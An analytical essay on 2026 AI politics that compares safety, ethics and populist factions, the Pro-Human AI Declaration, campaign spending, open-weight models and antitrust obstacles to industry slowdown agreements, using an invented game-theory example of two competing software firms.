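Most of the left column consists of things a legislator could ban or require, while the right column mostly states aims. A government could try to avoid monopolies by breaking companies up, building a public alternative or relaxing the rules for start-ups, and the declaration doesn't specify which. Both a socialist and a free-market conservative can sign its wording, which objects to monopolies partly for the sake of entrepreneurs. The Project Liberty Institute noted in its endorsement that some provisions on liability and on keeping AI markets competitive would need elaboration.

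The declaration is more specific about punishment. Its last section calls for legal liability for developers and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, and says companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them. These penalties target individuals, but they would change the incentives of everyone in the same position, so they could count as structural remedies under the test Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in 2019.

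The most structural passage in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the preamble, which describes a race to replace people that concentrates power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". The original document attributes the preamble to the institute alone, and the signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles that follow. We therefore can't infer from a teachers' union's endorsement that its leaders think competition is the root cause of AI risk.

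None of the declaration's 33 principles mentions racial bias or any other kind of discrimination, the environmental harm AI causes, or the poorly paid people who label its training data. Privacy, religious practice, family bonds and children's attachment to chatbots all have their own clauses. An AI ethics researcher could agree with nearly everything in the declaration and still notice that the field's central subject was missing. The declaration did accommodate some of the newer catastrophic-risk theories. Its clause about humanity's control over its future is close to *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose co-author David Krueger signed the declaration.

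### Who signed, and who didn't

By December 2026, the online copy of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) listed about 300 organisations. The better-known names are more informative than the total, which doesn't mean much because several organisations appear twice and others are small businesses, including a travel agent and a sports photography site.

Besides the Future of Life Institute, the catastrophic-risk side included ControlAI, Encode and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced systems. These groups are not all independent of each other. Fortune (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute is Pause AI's largest funder. About 20 of the individual endorsers list the institute as their affiliation.

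Their partners came from well outside AI research:

- Unions included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.
- Religious supporters included the Congress of Christian Leaders and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals.
- Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Tech Oversight Project were among the groups that campaign on corporate power or good government.
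- Parents' groups also joined, some of them led by people who blame technology companies for a child's death.

The best-known signatory from AI ethics is Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of AI Now. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on AI and human rights, also signed, as did some academics who teach ethics and a few smaller organisations with "ethics" in their names. But the list does not include AI Now itself, Data & Society, AlgorithmWatch or Timnit Gebru's institute DAIR. Gebru, Emily Bender, Kate Crawford and Alondra Nelson are not on it either. The Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project, whose staff contributed to AI Now's report on corporate power, are also missing, although the declaration has a clause against monopolies.

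A missing name isn't criticism, and it doesn't show that somebody refused to sign, because the organisers may not have asked. AI Now organises political events and comments on legislation, so general reluctance to enter politics can't explain its absence. A more likely reason is who else was involved. Bannon is one of the most prominent signatories, and scholars who study how governments use AI against migrants and minorities might not want their names beside his. Some of them had also spent three years criticising the Future of Life Institute.

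Several people who had worked on earlier academic efforts to connect the two fields signed the declaration, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had spoken at the 2023 Stanford workshop, and Stuart Russell. But they and Krueger all come from AI safety. The declaration is good evidence that catastrophic-risk campaigners can find allies by talking about corporate power, but those allies were mainly unions, churches, parents and consumer groups.

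### Why safety campaigners widened their message

Warnings about extinction do not recruit many people, which gave safety groups a practical reason to look for such partners. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of former marketing professionals who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

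*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a trial in Britain that reached a similar result. The Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction motivated people least, scoring 14 out of 100. Extinction might still be the most important risk, but campaigners who want to mobilize many people have good reason to start with another harm.

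Catastrophic-risk researchers had been writing about competition and disempowerment for years, so this doesn't prove that the new interest in power is a recruiting tactic, though critics could take it that way. The interest can be both sincere and useful for recruiting. In the press release, Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, warned of power in the hands of "a handful of billionaires and their machines".

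But the emphasis changes with the audience. Beside its principles, the declaration displays a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 73% want to protect children from manipulative AI, 72% want companies to be legally responsible for harm, and 69% want to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe. None of the displayed figures is about monopolies. Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate power, promotes the same text in its petition *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) as a fight against billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman who want to get even richer. The declaration's endorsers include the billionaire Richard Branson.

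### Two assemblies in five weeks

The alliance then gained a permanent organisation, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Aguirre co-founded. It has more than 50 member organisations, and its steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Bengio's research institute Mila, the Omidyar Network, Project Liberty and Ergo Impact.

On its website, the coalition complains that a handful of corporations are deciding how AI works, who owns people's data and who captures the value. Much of this resembles AI Now's criticism, but the coalition's programme is milder. It plans to coordinate policy work, design safer and more open AI systems, help countries other than the United States and China to cooperate, test campaign messages, and create demand for better products. None of this directly involves breaking up companies or taking AI into public ownership. Critics of concentrated wealth may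 find it awkward that eBay's billionaire founder created the Omidyar Network and another billionaire, Frank McCourt, founded Project Liberty. The coalition's list of members includes the Atlantic Council and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, but neither AI Now nor AlgorithmWatch.

The Future of Life Institute held a public event called the Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September 2026. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026), published the day before, listed speakers including Sanders, Bannon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, San Francisco's Catholic archbishop and the actor Ashley Judd. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a week earlier, was to speak in person.

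Bannon accused "the Oligarchs" of lying about the dangers of AI. Other speakers had more specific aims. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, wanted politicians to give safety the same importance as innovation, and praised an agreement in which Microsoft had promised not to train AI on students' data. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children and refused to trade a good online safety law for a bad AI law. These goals are compatible, but a government could meet Weingarten's and Garcia's goals without slowing the race that worried Coxon. Curi thought it was far from settled whether such alliances would change policy.

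The political mixture extended beyond celebrities. *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a meeting of Humans First, one of the declaration's signatories, at which nearly 75 New Yorkers, some MAGA conservatives and others progressive environmentalists, discussed concentrated wealth and power in AI. One of the organisers, Jeremy Ornstein, is listed as an endorser of the declaration under the Center for AI Safety. The organisers told one Manhattan audience that the group is nonpartisan, but Spitfire News found MAGA figures throughout its social media.

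Right-wing critics of corporate power also have concerns that AI ethics researchers may not share. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* says that right-wing populists object both to a tiny, unaccountable elite and to AI's effects on families and local communities. It says their proposals are sometimes vague, particularly about labour, an uncomfortable subject for Republicans. AI Now and the unions would make workers' bargaining power one of their top priorities. So conservatives and progressives can agree that technology companies have too much power while disagreeing about who should have it instead.

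The AI Now Institute held its own gathering, the People's AI Assembly, in New York on 19 October with the labour-focused media organisation More Perfect Union. The institute lists Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the former competition regulator Lina Khan, and the writers Arundhati Roy, Karen Hao and Naomi Klein among the participants. Mamdani argued that the rapid spread of AI is not inevitable and backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres.

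Two days later Klein told Democracy Now!, in *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026), that resistance to AI is "really a resistance to oligarch power". Bannon had used nearly the same word in September. But none of these speakers was on the program that Curi reported for the Pro-Human Assembly. Klein had just co-written a book called *End Times Fascism* with Astra Taylor, and she seems very unlikely to have wanted to appear with Bannon. Taylor was more worried about debt. She warned that AI companies' circular financing of one another could lead to a crash like that of 2008. She and Klein wanted to use any such crash to demand better public services.

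The title of Coda Story's article about the People's AI Assembly, *Who will get to define the danger?*, fairly describes what still separated the two gatherings. A former Anthropic employee who feared extinction was a main attraction in September. After the October event, Brian Merchant, AI Now's journalist in residence, published *The big tech defectors you're not hearing about*, a title that seems aimed at the publicity people like Coxon had received.

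AI Now's partners in October were also mostly politicians, writers and labour campaigners. Both groups had looked for allies with a public following, and neither event did much to bring together AI ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers.

### Separate factions with separate money

After the November 2026 midterm elections, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) still listed AI safety, AI ethics and "AI populists" as three of six separate factions. The populists' first question about AI is who has power over it. Gage had earlier called them the accountability wing of the progressive movement. She had also noted that the ethics and safety camps were competing for regulators' attention, and that the argument over TESCREAL had left "open wounds". These are one observer's categories, and an organisation such as AI Now could reasonably belong to two of them, but the campaign money was divided along similar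 lines.

Political committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million. The pro-industry side, which Gage calls the Tech Right, spent $27.9 million, and the safety and populist committees together spent $44.4 million. AI ethics had no political spending. The table compares the safety and populist factions, which both spent money to oppose the industry's preferred candidates.

| | AI safety | AI populists |
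|---|---|---|
| Main sources of money | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to Public First Action, and some of its researchers | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors |
| Main aim | Binding rules for the leading laboratories, with support from both parties | Make the AI industry's money politically toxic and Democrats the party that opposes it |
| Result | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost | Every candidate it targeted lost |

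These aims conflict. A candidate who refuses all money from AI companies has to refuse Anthropic's, which was the safety faction's largest source of funds. Making AI a Democratic issue also undermines efforts to support Republicans who favour regulation. The populists receive industry money too. In September the largest single donor to Guardrails Alliance, one of their two main committees, was an OpenAI employee who had given $200,000.

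The factions sometimes supported the same candidate. In a Democratic primary in New York, committees from both factions backed Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. They spent $21.3 million, including only $395,000 from Guardrails Alliance, against $8.2 million from an industry committee. Bores lost 39% to 35%. Gage concluded that the race was better evidence about the limits of AI money in general than about the limits of the industry's money.

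The populists' perfect record in November should also be read with care. Gage reports that all 11 of their targets lost, but only ten candidates were involved, because both committees had targeted the Ohio senator Jon Husted. Most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage herself says the effect of the money is hard to separate from the general swing.

Opposition to data centres united left and right more effectively than any declaration did. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. People could vote that way because they disliked corporate power, expected higher electricity bills or didn't want a large building nearby. Catastrophic-risk campaigners who want to slow AI down could welcome the results for a different reason, although a local defeat may only move the data centre elsewhere. Unions disagreed,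 since the building trades wanted the construction jobs while the teachers' unions were helping to fund Guardrails Alliance. Even some AI populists thought data centres were the wrong issue to attach to AI regulation.

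## Do the same structural words name different concerns?

In 2026 the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaigned against the concentration of power in AI companies, but their programmes had little in common. Different allies and old quarrels are part of the reason. Another is that people use the same words for two different kinds of structural account of harm.

### Coordination failure and domination

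In a coordination failure, all the competitors would gain from shared restraint, but each would lose out by holding back alone. The usual example is AI companies racing to cut corners on safety, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, citing work by Amanda Askell and others. In domination, some people gain from an arrangement that harms others, so they have a reason to keep it. Domination in this sense doesn't require anyone to act wrongly. In Young's story of Sandy, the landlords followed the rules and benefited from them.

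The AI race and the housing shortage are both structural by the test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in 2019, because one laboratory that slows down doesn't end the race and one landlord who lowers a deposit doesn't end the shortage. It is more revealing to ask whether the people who keep the problem going would agree to end it if they could trust each other. Racing companies would, but landlords who profit from a shortage would not.

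| | Coordination failure | Domination |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Each competitor expects to lose ground if it alone holds back | Some people profit from terms that others cannot easily refuse |
| Victims | The competitors themselves, often with everybody else | People with little say, such as tenants, patients and low-paid staff |
| Responsibility | Spread among competitors, none of whom can stop alone | Heavier for those who gain and could change the terms |
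| Time | Often a future disaster that may happen only once | Mostly losses that people already suffer, year after year |
| Evidence | Incentives, near misses and forecasts | Records of who gains and who loses |
| Remedy | An agreement or law that binds every competitor | A transfer of money, rights or control |

These are tendencies. A race can kill somebody today, and a monopoly could last for generations.

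Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered both kinds, since their article also mentioned monopolies. But its hopeful ending fits only coordination failure. They expected rivals to cooperate once leaders realised that structural risks are collective risks, with "mutual gains" from addressing them, but a monopolist would have no such gain. They also thought the biggest obstacle to domestic regulation was usually regulators' lack of resources and competence. The AI Now Institute instead tells campaigners to target the ways the industry works against ordinary people's interests, which makes the companies the obstacle.

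### An invented example

In an invented example, two firms sell software that plans warehouse shifts. When orders are slow, the software sends staff home without pay. Employers buy it for this reason, and the staff together lose $8 million a year when it works as intended.

Each firm also decides whether to test its software for faults. A firm earns $13 million a year before counting the effects of this decision, and testing costs $3 million. A firm that skips testing can release new versions sooner, and so takes $4 million from a rival that tests. But each untested product costs both firms $3 million on average, because a serious failure would put customers off this kind of software. The table shows the annual results in millions of dollars.

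| Choices | Firm A | Firm B | Warehouse staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 10 | 10 | −8 |
| A cuts testing, B tests | 14 | 3 | −8 |
| A tests, B cuts testing | 3 | 14 | −8 |
| Both cut testing | 7 | 7 | −8 |

Firm A earns more by cutting its tests whatever Firm B does. It earns $14 million instead of $10 million if B tests, and $7 million instead of $3 million if B cuts. Firm B faces the same choice, so both cut and earn $7 million, although both would prefer $10 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A binding agreement with a $5 million fine for skipping tests solves it, because each firm then earns more by testing, whatever the other does. The race ends, and the firms together earn $6 million more. The staff still lose $8 million, because the agreement doesn't cover what the software does when it works.

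This result assumes that testing makes no difference to the staff. Suppose instead that failures hurt them too, perhaps because a crash delays their wages, and they lose another 5 on average for each untested product. They then lose 18 when both firms cut testing and 8 under the agreement. They would have good reason to support the agreement, and would still have a grievance afterwards. If a failure could kill everyone, the remaining loss of 8 would look small by comparison.

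The two problems coincide completely only if the competitors would like to stop doing what hurts the third group. Suppose both firms would willingly sell software that gives staff a week's notice of their shifts, but don't because each expects to lose customers to the other. A pact on notice would then end both the race and the staff's loss. The Uber crash was probably close to this, since competitive pressure produced the risk and a pedestrian suffered for it. But if employers would pay less for software that gives notice, so that each firm earned 8 instead of 10, neither firm would propose the pact and somebody else would have to impose it.

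### Safety, accountability, power and democracy

The September 2026 version of Gage's guide to AI politics lists words that the factions use differently. According to the guide, "safety" means extinction risk to the AI safety faction, bias and discrimination to AI ethics, and protecting children to MAGA conservatives. To the Tech Right, it means disguised regulatory capture, in which an industry gets control of its own regulation.

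The factions' own documents mostly support the list, but their concerns overlap more than it suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names losing control of AI first, but also includes cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. The AI Now Institute, like the Tech Right, suspects capture. It complains that interest in existential risk brought governments closer to the technology industry, and that most work in the name of safety has been voluntary and led by companies. But AI Now fears that big companies will write weak rules for themselves, whereas the Tech Right fears they will write strict ones to keep out rivals.

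Catastrophic-risk researchers also disagree with each other about how to use these words. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI research if that became necessary. They wanted time to address "emerging risks". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the phrase "mealy-mouthed" insofar as it could cover both today's hacking incidents and the replacement of humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because it let more people sign.

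Gage says that "accountability" means testing models to the safety faction, and antitrust cases and subpoenas to AI populists. Gage's account of the safety side is too narrow. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that without effective government oversight, people like them were among the few who could hold the companies "accountable to the public". They wanted freedom to criticise their employers, The Hill reported. The Mozilla Foundation's *Sign the Petition* uses "accountability" to mean enforceable rules and rejects self-regulation. These two meanings are fairly similar, and both differ from a company passing a test it chose itself.

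Gage defines the populists by their interest in who has power, but "power" isn't on Gage's list. The Future of Life Institute objects to power in "unaccountable institutions", which could mean a company, a government or the machines that run them. When AI Now writes about power, it usually means the market and political power of technology companies.

The same count of companies can support opposite conclusions. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that AI had no problem with concentration, and called it a blessing to have at least five leading laboratories whose models overtook each other every week (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*). A catastrophic-risk researcher would see the weekly overtaking as the race. A critic of corporate power would think five companies very few to control such an important technology.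 If there were only two, the researcher might be relieved, but the critic would be more worried.

"Democratize AI" has at least three meanings. Gage distinguishes the open-source deregulation that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants from the public ownership and access that Mozilla and AI populists want. Mozilla's petition fits the second meaning, since it calls for AI as a public resource and for policies against monopoly. Mozilla's *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* also calls for "structural changes" that tackle the root causes of present harms. For Amodei, "democratic coordination" means that governments and companies in democratic countries agree on how fast to go. A country could join such an agreement without consulting its citizens about AI.

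Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that new international norms need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, ways to monitor them, and the political means to punish anyone who crosses them. People can use the same word for years without noticing that they lack a shared definition, but they're more likely to notice when somebody tries to draw the lines.

### Open-weight models

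The dispute over open models predates the letters of 2026. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* argued in 2023 that openness would reduce current and future harms. It called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society from large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst."

On 24 July 2026, technology companies made a similar argument in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter on Microsoft's website. They wrote that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They argued that open weights would let many researchers find faults and would prevent AI's gains from ending up in a few hands. The signatories admitted that a developer loses control of a model after releasing its weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

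Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla both signed, although Gage describes them as having different ideas of democratising AI. OpenAI and Google also signed, although they mostly sell closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Anthropic did not sign. It was worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights, according to Simon Willison.

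Open weights have mixed effects on a race. They may weaken the reason to hurry, because a lead is worth less if everyone can soon download a model nearly as good. But they also help slower developers catch up, and an agreement among five companies will achieve little if hundreds of others can continue from a downloaded model. A catastrophic-risk researcher has good reason to fear the second effect more, because nobody can recall the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous.

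The effects on incumbents are just as mixed. A hospital that can run its own model depends less on OpenAI or Anthropic, but it still needs chips and data centres. The letter's signatories include Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Microsoft, which can profit from selling these whoever makes the model. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* goes further and suggests stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers, and keeping companies that build foundation models out of related markets. The limit on investment might suit both groups of researchers, since it would also take some money out of the AI race.

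The letter's signatories promise greater control to customers, meaning organisations that use AI. In the invented example, the customers are the employers. An open model would let them adapt the shift-planning software and change suppliers freely, but the staff would still lose the same $8 million. Openness would help the staff only if someone, such as a union, used it to inspect the software or build a better version, and could also make employers adopt it.

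*Pacing the Frontier* came out four days after the open-weights letter. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that its signatories included staff from the same companies that had just championed openness. Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that the two letters are compatible because they address different levels of the industry. The open-weights letter would spread adaptable models throughout the economy, while *Pacing the Frontier* would manage the most advanced models in a way that could make a few companies indispensable for defining the dangers and writing the rules.

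This is a fair warning about where both policies could lead, but it describes *Pacing the Frontier* less accurately. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort and did not ask for any company to run it. The two letters also conflict in practice, because every open release of a powerful model makes a later slowdown harder to enforce.

### A slowdown agreed among companies

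In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause its most advanced work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A month later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as unable to risk slowing down alone.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang instead compare the race to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone keeps to their post. Every hunter would rather catch the stag together than a hare alone, and goes after the hare only if they stop trusting the others.

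A small change to the invented example shows the difference. Suppose one untested product is enough to ruin the market, so each firm loses 8 if either or both skip testing. If only one firm skips testing, it now earns 9, less than the 10 it would earn if both tested, and the other firm loses 2. If both skip testing, they earn 5 each. Each firm will therefore test if it trusts the other to test and skip testing if it doesn't, so these firms need reliable evidence about each other more than they need fines.

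Landemore and Tang see two linked races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. They doubt that evaluators could reassure a rival government if the laboratories hired them and chose the danger thresholds. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. Unlike a simple pact between competitors, an assembly could include people who lose out when AI works as intended. Whether that helped them would depend on whether the assembly could decide anything besides the pace of AI development.

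American competition law is a more immediate problem. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering their reasons. Felstead argues that a pause could look like such an agreement. Under a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer would stop work when its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause similar models until somebody had dealt with the danger. The commitments, notices and penalties that would make this scheme work are also the evidence a prosecutor would need to prove an illegal agreement.

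Safety might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. Engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers may not want to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

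The invented example helps explain the law's suspicion. If the firms agreed to keep prices high instead of agreeing to test, their profits could be exactly the same: 10 each if both keep the deal, 14 for a firm that breaks it alone, and 7 each if both break it. The firms would still have solved a coordination problem, but as a cartel, and the third group would be customers, who lose from the agreement. The firms' gains alone therefore can't show whether a pact protects the public.

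On 12 September, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (*Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, Fortune, 2026). They argued that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They did not object to a company slowing down by itself, but said the law forbids competitors to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). This gives "accountability" another meaning, in which companies answer to their customers through competition.

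Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer in a consumer lawsuit seeking faster AI progress, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. Safety campaigners use the same warning to argue for a slowdown.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but also offer a way to organise safety talks until Washington takes the lead. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asks the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with independent verification, but says this should not replace government action. These positions differ more over who should set the terms of the talks than over whether companies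 should hold them.

### Licensing the leading developers

A licence would avoid some of these difficulties. If every developer has to pass the same tests before releasing an advanced model, none gains by skipping them. Felstead makes the related point that companies obeying a statutory duty to stop are plainly not conspiring.

The objection is that large companies can afford a licence more easily than small ones. Suppose the invented example included a third firm, which earns only $2 million a year before paying for tests and sells software that gives warehouse staff a week's notice. Required tests costing $3 million would put it out of business. The two large firms would have one fewer rival, and the staff would lose the product that was best for them.

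Some AI bills try to spare small companies the regulatory burden by applying only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but start-ups dispute that this works, according to Lawfare. The exemption also does more to protect competition than to prevent catastrophe, because a small company with a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe as easily as a large one.

The investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but it doesn't show which companies within an industry will thrive.

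In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) attacks Amodei's plans from the other direction. He agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he believes Amodei is sincere. But he thinks all of Amodei's proposals happen to benefit Anthropic, which is ahead in the AI race and already uses the testing practices it wants the government to require of others.

Karpf's best example is Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those bank supervisors. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the company's funders raise the evaluators' pay to match the engineers', the evaluators depend on the people they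 are supposed to check.

Amodei has since answered part of this. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and include measures to pace the most advanced work. A law would meet Karpf's objection that the arrangement is voluntary, but it would not settle who pays the evaluators or whether they examine anything beyond the dangers Anthropic has in mind.

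The same essay defends Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy, in which a company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. Amodei writes that this works better if you are the leading company, although being ahead also speeds up the field. Someone worried about coordination failure would find a careful leader useful, while someone worried about domination would see a theory that gives a company a public-spirited reason to stay ahead as part of the problem. Both can accept Amodei's evidence that competitors copied Anthropic, because their disagreement is about whether any private company should have that much influence.

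### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

People with different concerns can still cooperate, because an incompletely theorized agreement requires only that they want the same measure. Two of the summer's open letters brought together people with very different reasons for signing. Mowshowitz observes that anyone could sign *Pacing the Frontier* without accepting a particular view of the danger. Fortune reports that the signatories included senior scientists at companies that normally compete fiercely. By one rough count, though, only about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and Google DeepMind signed.

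Many people also hold both concerns. Amodei worries about economic disruption as well as losing control. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, wants democratic processes to decide the pace of progress and thinks this requires companies to give the public more information. Landemore and Tang respond to the race by proposing a change in who gets to decide. The two concerns are compatible, since the same company can be trapped in a race and profit from people who have no say in it.

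A law requiring independent evaluators is probably the best candidate for such an agreement. Amodei has proposed one. Altman says OpenAI welcomes a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. Even the subscribers who sued the companies do not object to those companies asking Congress for regulation. Karpf wants any monitoring to have the force of government behind it. AI ethics researchers could support the law if evaluators also had to examine what a system does to people when it works as intended.

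Agreement on the measure may not be enough for that last condition. In the invented example, one law could require both testing and a week's notice of shifts. Each firm would gain $3 million from the testing rule and lose $2 million from the notice rule, so the firms would accept both if they could not get the testing rule alone. If they already had the testing rule, they would lobby against the notice rule. The staff therefore have the most bargaining power before the race ends, while the companies still need something from the public, such as a law or an antitrust waiver.
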